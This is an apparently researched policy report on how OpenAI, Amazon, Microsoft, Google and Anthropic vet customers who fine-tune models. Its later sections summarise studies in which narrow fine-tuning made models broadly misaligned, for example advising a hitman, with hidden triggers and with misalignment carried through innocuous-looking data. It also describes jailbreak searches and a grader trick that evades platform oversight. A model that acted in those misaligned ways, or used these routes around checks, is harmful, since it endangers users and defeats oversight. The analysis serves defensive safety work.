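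The partner gives its data to OpenAI, which trains the model and serves it only to that partner. OpenAI promised not to reuse the data or train other models on the result. The launch terms do not include a copy of the weights for the partner.

By April 2024 OpenAI had discussed custom models with dozens of customers. *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) described two services. One of them, assisted fine-tuning, started from a finished model, like the public service, but OpenAI's technical teams worked with the customer. They could change training settings that the public service did not offer, and they helped the customer prepare its data and tests.

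SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company with more than 30 million subscribers, used this service over several weeks to tune GPT-4 for customer service in Korean. OpenAI reported a 35% improvement over standard GPT-4 in the quality of conversation summaries and a 33% improvement in recognising what a customer wanted. Satisfaction scores rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5. OpenAI did not explain how it measured summary quality or whose satisfaction it recorded.

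For a fully custom-trained model, OpenAI's researchers can change much more of the training. They can add a stage called mid-training, in which the model is trained on large amounts of specialist text, and redesign post-training, which teaches it how to respond and what to refuse. OpenAI calls this training a model "from scratch", but its main example started from an existing model.

That example was a case-law model for Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Harvey had already tried public fine-tuning and retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, but neither was good enough for open-ended legal research. According to OpenAI's *Harvey*, Harvey's lawyers explained how such research works, and OpenAI's researchers explained which parts of the training they could change. They began with case law from Delaware, then added case law from the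 rest of the United States, for a total of about 10 billion tokens.

Harvey had lawyers from ten of the largest law firms compare the custom model's answers side by side with GPT-4's. They preferred the custom model 97% of the time. Harvey's co-founder Winston Weinberg said this was usually because its answers were longer and more complete. OpenAI also reported a relative increase of 83% in factual responses, so if GPT-4 had given 40 factual responses in 100, the custom model would have given about 73. Both comparisons were with standard GPT-4, not with the fine-tuned and retrieval systems Harvey had already tried, so they do not show how much the custom training added to those cheaper methods.

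OpenAI has also built a biology model with Retro Biosciences, a start-up that studies ageing. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes how OpenAI further trained a smaller version of GPT-4o, mostly on protein sequences, plus biological text and data on proteins' 3D structures. Retro's scientists used the resulting model, GPT-4b micro, to redesign proteins that turn ordinary adult cells back into stem cells. For one of these proteins, more than 30% of the model's suggestions outperformed the natural version in the laboratory, whereas fewer than 10% usually do in traditional screening. OpenAI has not made the model broadly available. The work shows that a developer can add a lot of ability to a model in a partnership, and a model that can redesign proteins needs more careful handling than one that summarises phone calls.

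### What has become of the programme

OpenAI does not appear to have announced an end to the custom models programme. In May 2026, it added a notice about closing self-service fine-tuning to the April 2024 announcement, and that notice does not mention custom models. But the newest examples of custom models are more than a year old, and OpenAI now does much of its tailored work through other services.

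The Decoder's *OpenAI's DeployCo subsidiary adopts Palantir's playbook* describes a consulting subsidiary whose engineers work at a client's offices and connect OpenAI's models to the client's data and tools. When OpenAI announced a network of outside consultants in June 2026, it argued that model capability no longer limited companies' gains from AI (OpenAI, 2026). If that is true for most clients, they have little reason to pay for a custom model.

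OpenAI has also begun making specialised models for whole professions. It built GPT-4b micro with one company, whereas GPT-Rosalind, introduced in April 2026, is open to any life-science organisation that OpenAI approves. Sharing a model across customers lets OpenAI test one model thoroughly instead of a new one for each partner, but a flaw would reach every customer.

SK Telecom has since worked with other suppliers. The Korea Times (2024) reported that it was building telecoms models from Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and its own A.X. The company later used GPT-4.1 models on Azure, and Microsoft called fine-tuning a critical step in that project. Any one developer therefore saw only part of the company's work with tuned models.

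### Amazon's Nova Forge

Amazon sells a different arrangement, in which it supplies the materials and the customer does the training. Moore (2025) reported at launch, in *AWS Nova Forge could be your company's cue to start building*, that Nova Forge costs $100,000 a year and lets customers build their own versions of Nova, Amazon's family of models, and run them on Bedrock. Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* lists Booking.com, Reddit, Sony and the drug developer Nimbus Therapeutics among the early customers.

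Customers can start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, from any of the main phases of training. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* recommends mixing the customer's data with data selected by Amazon, so that the model keeps general skills such as reasoning. Starting early also makes the model less safe, because a checkpoint from before post-training has probably not learned to refuse much. Amazon provides a toolkit for aligning the model with its responsible-AI guidelines, but lists it as a feature of the service, not a requirement. Customers can also run reinforcement training with scoring functions that stay on their own systems.

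To get access to Nova Forge, an administrator requests a subscription and waits for the Nova team to approve it by email. AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup* describes the technical steps but gives no criteria for approval.

Amazon's checks after release are lighter than Microsoft's standard monitoring on Azure. Customers can also run Forge models on SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service, where classifiers look for harmful content. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* states that no human will review the model's inputs or outputs. This protects confidential data, but it also means that nobody at Amazon judges ambiguous cases.

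Amazon can also relax a model's safeguards for businesses it approves. The settings, introduced in October 2025, apply to the first versions of Nova Lite and Nova Pro. They are mainly for using those models, although AWS also documents them for custom models. *Teaching models to forget*, HKU SPACE's copy of an AWS article, lists the four areas they cover: safety (dangerous activities, weapons and controlled substances), sensitive content (profanity, nudity and bullying), fairness, and security, which includes malware. Protections for children and privacy stay fixed.

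Under AWS's *Amazon Nova Lite and Pro Customizable Content Moderation Settings*, customers can relax security alone, the other three areas together, or all four, so a film studio that needs a model to write swearing would also get looser rules on weapons and drugs. This may be simpler for Amazon to run, but it gives some customers more freedom than their approved purpose requires. Customers ask an Amazon account manager whether their business qualifies, and that manager also has a commercial relationship to maintain.

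Some customers have good reasons to work with harmful material. A content moderation model, like the classifier that Ayala tried to train on Azure, has to learn from the content it is meant to catch. Reddit built such a model with Nova Forge. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a summary of an Amazon conference session, reports that the model's precision (the share of flagged posts that deserved flagging) rose by 26 percentage points and that it missed 25% fewer threats.

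In July 2026, Business Insider reported that Amazon was cutting back its Nova AI models. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) listed Nova Forge among the products that would reportedly continue, but noted that Amazon had cut jobs in model customisation and post-training. Amazon scheduled Nova Premier, its high-end model, for retirement in September.

On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo, a model whose weights anyone can download. According to ITPro's *AWS unveils Amazon Ergo, a new open-weight AI model* (2026), the free licence lets businesses fine-tune, modify and redistribute it, and an AWS executive described it as "in the mix on the frontier". Amazon does not seem to have closed Nova Forge, but its approval process now protects much less, because an applicant refused access to Nova's checkpoints can retrain Ergo on its own hardware. Anews' *Amazon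 unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026) notes that Amazon's acceptable use policy still applies, but the company has no obvious way to monitor a copy running elsewhere.

### Models for governments

In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies. Only people who work in classified environments can use them. Anthropic built the models around feedback from government customers, who wanted better handling of intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and languages important to national security. The models also refuse less often when working with classified information. Anthropic calls them custom models but does not explain how it trained them or whether the agencies supplied data.

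A general-purpose model that refuses to discuss documents marked secret is useless to an intelligence analyst, so it is reasonable for models built for analysts to refuse less. Such models would be dangerous in almost anyone else's hands, so Anthropic restricts them to the setting they were built for. Anthropic says they went through the same rigorous safety testing as its other models, but outsiders cannot check this, and the usual tests may need adapting for models that are supposed to refuse less.

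The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* reported that the Pentagon later cancelled Anthropic's contracts after the company refused to allow its technology to be used for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the dispute had led to two lawsuits. The dispute was about permitted uses, not retraining, and the article does not mention Claude Gov. The case still shows that a developer can refuse a very important customer, though Anthropic lost contracts by doing so.

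OpenAI has also worked for the US Department of Defense. AiNews described a programme in which OpenAI's engineers work inside client organisations and fit GPT-4o into their systems. Much of this work is building tools around a model, so it does not clearly show that the department received a retrained model.

### How well developer-run training controls misuse

OpenAI's partnerships share the main advantages of the GPT-5 beta, since there are few customers and OpenAI keeps the weights. Working together for weeks also makes it hard for a customer to keep up a false story. For example, a company pretending to build a legal research tool would need lawyers who could explain legal research.

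Staff cannot read all the data. Ten billion tokens is roughly 7.5 billion words, which would take one person about 250 years to read at 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year. OpenAI's researchers could have checked where Harvey's data came from and read samples, which is reasonable for court opinions. That would work less well for a partner's private records, where a harmful set as small as Qi and colleagues' ten examples would be easy to miss. The safeguard comes more from the researchers controlling the training and being able to test the result than from reading the data.

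The developer's commercial interests work against careful vetting. The Decoder identified Harvey as an OpenAI investment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is an investor in Retro, and Maginative's *OpenAI Partners with Retro Biosciences to Engineer Stem Cell Proteins with AI* puts his stake at $180 million. OpenAI disclosed his investment when it described the research. None of this suggests that either company misused a model, and investors may know a business better than any reviewer. But an employee with doubts about such a partner would have to raise them with people who wanted the project to succeed. A large fee creates a similar pressure even without an investment.

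Outside testing could correct for this, but there is little sign of it. The published results for SK Telecom, Harvey and Retro measure how well the models performed their intended tasks. They do not include refusal rates before and after training, so they do not show whether the training weakened the models' safeguards. Independent researchers also cannot examine a model that only one customer can use. A developer could give a few testers temporary access under a confidentiality agreement, and they would not need to see the partner's data.

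Partnerships also tend to involve the changes that would do the most damage in the wrong hands. Retro worked with a model that designs proteins, and US agencies have one that is more willing to discuss classified material. In each case the developer relaxed a limit or added a skill because it trusted the customer, so misjudging that customer would do more harm than misjudging an ordinary one. Misuse by an employee who leaves for a rival, or by a thief who gets hold of a partner's login, would also do more harm, and neither would have taken part in the weeks of meetings that led the developer to trust the partner.

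## Fine-tuning through Bedrock, Azure and Vertex AI

In a custom-model partnership, the developer's staff work directly with the customer, but a company that fine-tunes a model through a cloud platform may never deal with the developer. The cloud company opens the account, takes payment, runs the training and keeps the records, so the developer depends largely on it for any vetting.

### What each company knows

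Bedrock separates the two roles most clearly, because Amazon sells other companies' models there alongside its own. A customer who uses Claude on Bedrock has obligations to both AWS and Anthropic. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* explains that a developer's licence terms may apply in addition to AWS's own. According to AWS's *Request access to models*, the customer accepts those terms by using the model for the first time, and an organisation that wants its lawyers to read them first has to block its staff from the model.

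AWS has a fuller record of who the customer is than the model developer does, since it holds the account, the payment method and the contact address. It also holds the customer's data. AWS runs each developer's models, and a copy of the developer's training software, in accounts that only the Bedrock team operates, so the developer can't see customers' prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic promised in 2024 that customers' training data would also stay in their AWS environment. When a customer fine-tuned Claude, AWS therefore ran Anthropic's software on examples that Anthropic had no ordinary way to read.

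*Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automatic systems that look for violations of AWS's terms or the model developer's. If they find a possible violation, AWS may email the customer with questions, and it can suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer has broken the terms or doesn't answer. An older version of AWS's service terms required customers to supply material that AWS reasonably requested to verify compliance, including copies of their applications. Under an archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, customers accept that Anthropic isn't responsible for the cloud platforms.

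Anthropic's firmest control is deciding when to retire the model. Retirement is an imprecise response to misuse because it affects every customer at once.

### Tuning Claude on Bedrock

Anthropic and AWS released fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku, then Anthropic's fastest and cheapest model, in preview on 10 July 2024. Customers had to contact their AWS account team or open a support ticket, so AWS could choose whom to admit. That changed on 1 November 2024, when the service became generally available in AWS's Oregon region. At the time, AWS described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for tuning Claude.

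Anthropic claimed in *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) that its tuning method preserved the Claude 3 models' low risk of harmful answers. This mattered more than any customer check, because it would have protected honest customers too. The announcement gave figures for usefulness, such as a 73% increase in positive feedback on agents' responses at SK Telecom, but none for harmful answers before and after tuning.

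Anthropic also fine-tuned Haiku to moderate internet forum comments, which raised its classification accuracy from 81.5% to 99.6%. The comments included insults, threats and explicit content, which a scan like Azure's might have rejected.

The service was generally available for about 16 months. AWS classed Claude 3 Haiku as a legacy model in Oregon on 10 March 2026, and its *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* states that customers can't start new tuning jobs on a legacy model. Customers who already had a tuned copy could keep using it until 10 September, when AWS removed the model from the region. The original model stayed available in a few other regions until November, but AWS had offered tuning only in Oregon.

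This appears to have ended the only way to fine-tune a Claude model on Bedrock, so Tessl's description of Claude as tunable there no longer holds. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed Claude 3 Haiku on 30 July, but the list was out of date, as it also included four of Meta's Llama 3.2 models that AWS had removed from the same region three weeks earlier. It named no other Claude model, and neither does the separate list for reinforcement fine-tuning. Both lists could be missing a newer offer, and AWS allows private arrangements with a developer after a model's retirement.

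The retirements left Bedrock customers with fewer text models to tune. The July list contained 12: seven Llama models, four of Amazon's own Nova models and one Claude model. By the end of September, AWS had either retired the seven Llama models in the region where customers could tune them or classed them as legacy, which left the four Nova models. Nova Forge, which has a separate approval process, also gives customers access to earlier checkpoints.

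AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) announced in February that customers can also use reinforcement fine-tuning on some open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen. Anyone can download these models, so refusing a customer would achieve little, as with Ergo.

AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* describes how customers can score answers with another model or with their own code, which runs on Lambda, AWS's service for running customers' programs. The grader therefore runs on Amazon's systems, but that doesn't mean anyone at Amazon reads it.

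### The form for new Claude customers

Until October 2025, Bedrock customers had to activate each model by hand. AWS then enabled most models automatically (*Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models*, 2025), but Anthropic kept a one-time form for new customers. The form covers the use of Claude, and AWS doesn't present it as a check on fine-tuning.

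Customers give their company's name, website and industry, say whether their users are inside or outside the company, and describe their plans in up to 8,192 characters. An individual or student without a company website can give a GitHub profile or personal portfolio instead. One submission can cover every account in the same AWS organisation, including accounts opened later for other projects.

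AWS grants access immediately after a customer successfully submits the form, so nobody can review the answers carefully first, though an automatic system could reject some submissions. In *Anthropic FTU form blocked*, a post on AWS's support forum, a customer reported an error despite having the right permissions and a valid payment card. The error message included instructions to open a support case and describe the intended use. The error may have resulted from a vetting decision, a fraud check or an ordinary fault.

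If Claude's safeguards later flag a customer's requests, a reviewer with access to the form could still compare them with the stated use. But customers who connect to Claude through bedrock-mantle, a second entry point to the same service, don't have to complete the form. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* says that Amazon sets the access criteria for each Claude model and that several models, including Claude Fable 5.1, are open to all Bedrock customers.

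AWS uses the customer's answers on the same form to grant or deny access in GovCloud, its separate cloud for US government work. So the form can support a use-case review, but in the ordinary regions it works more like a registration.

### Tuning OpenAI's models on Azure

Microsoft has the same role on Azure that AWS has on Bedrock. It scans training files, tests tuned models and reviews flagged use, while OpenAI supplies the models. OpenAI's closure of self-service fine-tuning applied only to its own platform. In late May 2026, two weeks after that platform closed to new tuning customers, Microsoft still listed reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini as generally available.

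A customer who moved to Azure had to train again but could reuse its examples and grader, perhaps after reformatting them. Microsoft would then run its own checks and might not know what OpenAI had found in the same file.

GPT-5 was harder to access, because customers needed an invitation through their Microsoft account team. In practice, the account team's knowledge of the customer replaces the identity check that OpenAI required for o4-mini.

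Microsoft also sees more of the grader than a provider might in a fully open-ended job, because Azure customers normally submit the scoring rules with the job. They can compare an answer with a reference, use GPT-4o or o3-mini as a judge, or write a Python program of up to 256 kilobytes. Microsoft runs the program in a restricted environment with no network access, so it can't fetch new instructions during training.

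The exception is an "endpoint grader", which sends each answer to a server of the customer's choice for scoring. A customer could change what that server rewards halfway through the job without changing anything Microsoft holds. Microsoft had this feature in private preview in May, which restricts how many customers could exploit it. It would make sense to limit it to customers Microsoft knows well, even after the feature is ready.

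Azure pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job when the cost of training and grading reaches $5,000. The customer can then resume it with no further cost limit. The pause protects customers from surprise bills, but Microsoft could also use it to inspect the partly trained model before the job continues.

### Gemini and Claude on Vertex AI

Google both develops Gemini and runs Vertex AI, so when a customer tunes Gemini there, one company is both developer and platform. In late 2025 the tunable models included the Gemini 2.5 series. Google had the contract, the training file, the tuned weights and the usage logs, and it could withdraw access without asking another company. It was in the same position as OpenAI on its own platform, and could in principle compare a customer's account history with the customer's training data and later use of the model.

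The 2.5 series dates from 2025, so unless Google has since opened newer models to tuning, its customers are also tuning models somewhat behind the frontier.

Google also sells Claude, in which case the model's developer and the platform's operator are again separate companies. Anthropic's terms for Claude on Vertex AI (Anthropic, 2024) allowed customers to use the model only in countries that Anthropic supported and barred them from using it to train competing models without approval. The terms don't cover how Google checks customers who tune Gemini. They show that a developer can apply its own restrictions on another company's platform, though it relies on the platform's operator to identify where customers really are.

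### From Anthropic's reviewers to Amazon's

Responsibility for checking how customers use Claude on Bedrock shifted to a different party during 2026. This involved Claude Fable, a series of models that customers use without retraining, but a similar change could happen with fine-tuning.

For earlier Claude models, customers' data had stayed within AWS. When Claude Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, customers had to choose the provider_data_share setting before they could use it. AWS explained that Anthropic required all prompts and answers to be kept for 30 days and open to human review, and that the data would leave AWS's security boundary. Anthropic wanted to find patterns of misuse that a single exchange would not reveal. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that customers had no alternative setting. A week after launch, AWS's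 *Data retention* still described sharing with Anthropic as a condition of access.

By the launch of Fable 5.1 on 1 September, AWS had replaced that arrangement. AWS told customers to choose a new setting, aws_review, under which Amazon's own staff do the human review and the data stays inside AWS. In November, a later version of AWS's *Data retention* applied the same rule to Fable 5 and stated that Bedrock did not currently share customers' content with model developers. Customers who had agreed to share data with Anthropic didn't need to do anything, because AWS treated that permission as covering its own review.

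Anthropic still sets the main condition, a 30-day minimum retention period that *Covered Models* applies to Fable models on every platform where they are available, including Microsoft's and Google's. On Bedrock, AWS stores all Fable traffic for up to 30 days and scans it automatically, and its staff may review what the scan flags. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS stores only flagged traffic and does not use human review.

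The change probably made Fable acceptable to customers who already trusted AWS with confidential data but didn't want to send it to a second company. It also gave the review to a company that knows more about the account behind the requests. But AWS sees only what happens on AWS, and Anthropic recognised the campaigns to copy Claude by their pattern across many accounts. If a network spread 900 accounts evenly over three platforms that reviewed only their own traffic, each platform would see 300 accounts and might not recognise the campaign.

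AWS could reduce this problem by telling Anthropic which accounts it has suspended, without sending any prompts. AWS's rule covers customers' content, so it is unclear from the rule whether AWS shares information about suspensions.

The arrangement is likely to change again. AWS and Anthropic are building Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible customers keep the stored data in their own AWS accounts, under their own encryption keys. AWS says the monitoring is automatic and requires no human review. Until the end of 2026, those customers can use Fable for internal purposes with no data storage. They will be easier to trust than most customers because they have to qualify, but AWS and Anthropic will have less evidence if that trust is misplaced.

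### The checks side by side

The table separates conditions on tuning from conditions on use, since most of the newer ones apply only to use.

| Platform | Offer | Tuning or use | What the customer had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku, preview from July 2024 | Tuning | Ask the AWS account team or open a support ticket |
| Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku, November 2024 to March 2026 | Tuning | Use the general service, without applying for the preview |
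| Bedrock | Claude models, 2026 | Use | Complete a one-time form, except through bedrock-mantle |
| Bedrock | Claude Fable, from September 2026 | Use | Agree to storage for up to 30 days and possible review by AWS staff |
| Azure | o4-mini, May 2026 | Tuning | Use the general service, without an invitation |
| Azure | GPT-5, from May 2026 | Tuning | Get an invitation through a Microsoft account team |
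| Vertex AI | Claude, under the 2024 terms | Use | Stay within the countries Anthropic supports |
| Google's and Microsoft's platforms | Claude Fable, 2026 | Use | Accept storage for at least 30 days by default |

The generally available services had their own checks, such as Azure's scan of training files. But Bedrock and Azure restricted access to fine-tuning most when the service was in preview or the model was unusually strong, much as OpenAI did on its platform.

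### Refused in one place, accepted in another

In May 2026, a company that had never tuned a model could no longer start on OpenAI's platform but could apparently start tuning o4-mini on Azure. The same may have been true of an organisation that had failed OpenAI's identity check, since Microsoft required no invitation. OpenAI's decision alone would not have kept such an organisation out, though Microsoft might have refused it for other reasons.

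This is a minor problem for the May closure, which wasn't a judgement on the companies it shut out. But when a provider turns away a customer over a false document, the second provider has to find the problem from scratch.

Anthropic's country restrictions carry over better from one platform to another. Its direct terms, its 2024 terms for Vertex AI and an undated copy of its terms for Bedrock all limit customers to supported countries, so on paper a company in a barred country is refused on all three. But the Bedrock and Vertex terms concern where customers use Claude, so a Chinese-owned subsidiary in Singapore could meet them and still break Anthropic's 2025 ownership rule. To block such a company, AWS and Google would need to apply the ownership rule too, and the Bedrock form has no question about shareholders.

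The storage rule for Fable is harder to avoid by changing platforms. A company that can't let anyone keep its data will face the same condition on Bedrock, Azure and Google's platform, unless it qualifies for an exemption. The rule works because it is a technical setting attached to the model, so it doesn't depend on the customer's honesty. On Bedrock, a request fails if the customer hasn't agreed to the rule.

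Published rules can show that refused customers had a second route, but not how many took it. Counting them would require the platforms to compare their lists of refused and suspended customers. For fine-tuning, the comparison would also have to include the reasons for refusal, to distinguish companies turned away because of their training data from those turned away because a preview was full.

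## Risks to people who use a vetted company's tuned model

An honest company can pass every check and still give the public a worse model than the one it started with. The model's users are the company's borrowers, patients or pupils, who have no contract with the provider and usually haven't been told that the company altered the model. Since 2025 researchers have learned a good deal about how such alterations go wrong, although much of the evidence comes from models trained on deliberately bad data.

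### When narrow training has broad effects

In February 2025, researchers reported that teaching a model to do one thing badly could make it behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes that experiment and several later ones. The researchers tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with insecure code and no warning about it. On new requests, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected.

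The researchers then asked the tuned model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used a second model to score the answers for harm. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, while the tuned version gave them 20% of the time. When a user complained about a husband, the tuned version suggested hiring a hitman. The rate was about 50% for a tuned GPT-4.1, and weaker models barely showed the effect. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are closed models, so the team had to tune them through OpenAI's hosted service.

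Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the users in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The researchers concluded that the model picks up on the intent the examples imply as well as their content. They also found that the insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests. A safety test that only counts refusals could therefore pass a model that gives dangerous advice, such as telling an unhappy spouse to hire a killer.

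A company that would never upload sabotaged code might still upload bad advice without realising it. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and personal finance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on either kind of wrong answer, but not after training on correct ones. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones, and a reviewer is more likely to miss them.

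A real company probably runs a lower risk than these rates suggest. The researchers had told an AI model to write the wrong answers. When they used data written by people, they saw broad misalignment only in models that had also become slightly incoherent or were already slightly misaligned. Betley and colleagues add that their questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

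### Causes, thresholds and repairs

OpenAI's researchers looked for a cause by comparing about 2.1 million internal features of GPT-4o (patterns of activity inside the model) before and after tuning. The feature with the strongest effect was one they named the "toxic persona". Increasing its activity made the original model misaligned, and reducing it made the tuned models behave better. This suggests that bad examples strengthen a general character already in the model. A provider could check a tuned copy for the same feature, but its customers could not, because they have no access to the model's internal activity.

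Other researchers doubt that the effect is so stable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but mainly because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could push models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) attributes the misalignment to excessive training. Cutting GPT-4o's learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, to 3% of its earlier value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task. But Betley and colleagues, who tracked an open model every ten steps, concluded that simply stopping training early would not separate the skill from the misalignment.

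The share of bad data matters a lot to an honest company, whose training file is probably mostly fine. OpenAI's researchers found that at least 75% of the coding examples had to be insecure before misalignment appeared, and that training on 200 harmless examples afterwards suppressed it completely. Both findings are less reassuring in light of *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which tested models with prompts that resembled the bad part of the training data.

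Researchers tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. In another test, the researchers tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary chat. Its misalignment rate on the standard questions stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the file was insecure code. When asked to answer in the form of Python code, however, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with only 20% insecure code, and some misalignment remained with 5%. Training on 10,000 good examples afterwards did not remove the effect. These experiments used artificial data, but they are the best reason to doubt a clean result on a general safety test.

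Cleaning the training file first would help if a company knew what to remove. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that statistical methods can locate the most damaging examples, but that those examples differ between models, so a file cleaned for one model may need cleaning again for its replacement. Some harmful data also looks harmless to any reader. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned GPT-4.1 write sequences of numbers and removed those with sinister associations, such as 666. Training a model on the remaining numbers could still pass on the misalignment. A company that uses its old tuned model to write examples for a new one might pass on a fault in the same way.

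### What harmless data does

A company can also make a model less safe by tuning it on harmless data, as Qi and colleagues showed in 2023. Most of the newer measurements use small open models, which researchers can train and inspect freely. In *RefusalGuard*, Llama-3.1-8B refused only about 61% to 66% of harmful requests after training on general instructions. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that three families of medically tuned models had become less safe than their originals and one had become safer.

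Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, found a smaller effect in 216 training runs on healthcare, legal and financial data. Compliance with harmful requests rose by 3.3 percentage points on average in the models that had safety training, and by 10.3 points for Gemma-2 2B on healthcare. Gemma-2 2B also lost roughly 6 to 7 points on a test of common falsehoods after healthcare or finance tuning, which may matter more to a patient than its compliance with harmful requests. Mixing safety examples into the training data as a remedy made things worse, raising compliance with harmful requests by 9.6 points on average.

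*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports the only one of these tests of harmless data that used a closed model through a hosted service. The model was GPT-4o-mini, and its tuned copies refused more often than the original, on average. But when they did answer requests for hateful content, some replies were more toxic, including a threat to kill somebody for voting. According to the log of one job, OpenAI spent about 13 minutes testing the copy against its usage policies before releasing it. So a hosted model tuned on harmless data seems considerably safer than the open-model figures suggest. However, this was a single trial of one small model in 2025, and OpenAI may have changed the process since.

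### A lender's support assistant

Suppose a lender wants an assistant to answer borrowers' questions. The company and its purpose are legitimate, so it passes Azure's checks and tunes GPT-4.1 on 6,000 old support chats. In 300 of them, staff told borrowers who had missed payments to take out a second loan. Nobody at the lender notices, because the chats are polite and the advice was once company practice.

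The lender then tests the model on 500 other chats by comparing its answers with what staff said at the time. The model scores 94%, and the lender puts it into use. The test cannot reveal the problem, because bad advice that matches what staff said counts as correct.

The most likely harm is that the assistant recommends second loans, as it learned to do. Ordinary training working as intended would explain this without emergent misalignment. Evidence from Dubiński and colleagues suggests a less likely harm, that the assistant could go further than the staff ever did, for instance by telling people in arrears to lie about their income. It might also be a little more willing than before to help someone forge a payslip.

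The table follows this lender through the checks that already exist.

| Check | What it examines | Would it notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and business checks | Who the lender is | No, because the lender is genuine |
| Use-case review | The stated purpose | No, because the purpose is acceptable and true |
| Scan of the training file | Violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm | Almost certainly not, because bad loan advice fits none of these |
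| Azure's test before release | Harmful replies in simulated conversations | Perhaps, if refusals had weakened a lot, but probably not the loan advice |
| The lender's accuracy test | Agreement with old answers | No, and it would reward the fault |
| Guardrails | Each prompt and answer | Only if an answer was openly violent, hateful or similar |
| Abuse monitoring | Harmful content and signs of bad intent over time | Probably not, because the borrowers' questions are innocent |
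| Complaints | What happened to a borrower | Possibly, if the borrower realised that the advice was bad |

A fairly small test would probably catch this problem. If the lender handles 50,000 conversations a month, a tenth of them involve missed payments, and 2% of those end in seriously bad advice, the model harms 100 people a month. A debt adviser who read the model's answers to 200 questions about missed payments would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one bad answer. But the lender would choose those questions only if it knew that tuned models can fail on the subjects in their training data while behaving well elsewhere.

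### What could protect end users

Testing after tuning is the most useful protection, and the provider and the company are each better able to do part of it. The provider can run the same general tests on the original and tuned models and tell the customer what changed, which is much more informative than a pass or fail. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that two models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour can misbehave in quite different ways, and that a low rate can hide a large shift in one behaviour. The company knows its borrowers or patients and can write test questions that resemble its own data.

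Both need to test again whenever the company retrains, even on the same training file. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a small Llama model complied with 73% of unsafe requests after one run and 82% after another. Only the random starting point differed between the runs. They also need to check the scoring. Paramkusham's first scoring program did not recognise refusals with curly apostrophes, which made one model look several times more dangerous than it was.

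Safety testing can also get an honest company's account flagged. While the researchers were testing GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI warned them that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten questions in the safety test. They could not resolve this before their deadline, so they dropped the questions. Providers that want customers to test their tuned models should let them register tests in advance.

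A tuned model can refuse plainly worded harmful requests and still comply when the wording changes. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined a medical version of Llama-2 that complied with none of 100 plainly worded harmful requests. An automated search for wording that gets past refusals succeeded 31% of the time. Copying the original model's internal signal for refusal into the tuned weights cut this to 4%. The method takes no further training but requires access to the weights, so on a hosted service only the provider could use it. Whether it works on a frontier model is unknown.

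Guardrails would not have helped the lender's borrowers much, but they would help a pupil whose school app no longer refused harmful requests. A provider could reasonably bar customers from switching off guardrails in any product open to the public, or at least ask for a new safety test first. A moderation team could justify an exemption because it needs to read violent posts, but a homework app has no such need.

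A company can easily tell people that it has modified a model, but that notice alone would do little for a borrower, who can't judge what it means. The notice becomes more useful if it names the company responsible and the original model, and gives the date of the last safety test. Journalists, regulators and consumer groups could then ask sensible questions, and a lender might hesitate to publish a test date from two years ago.

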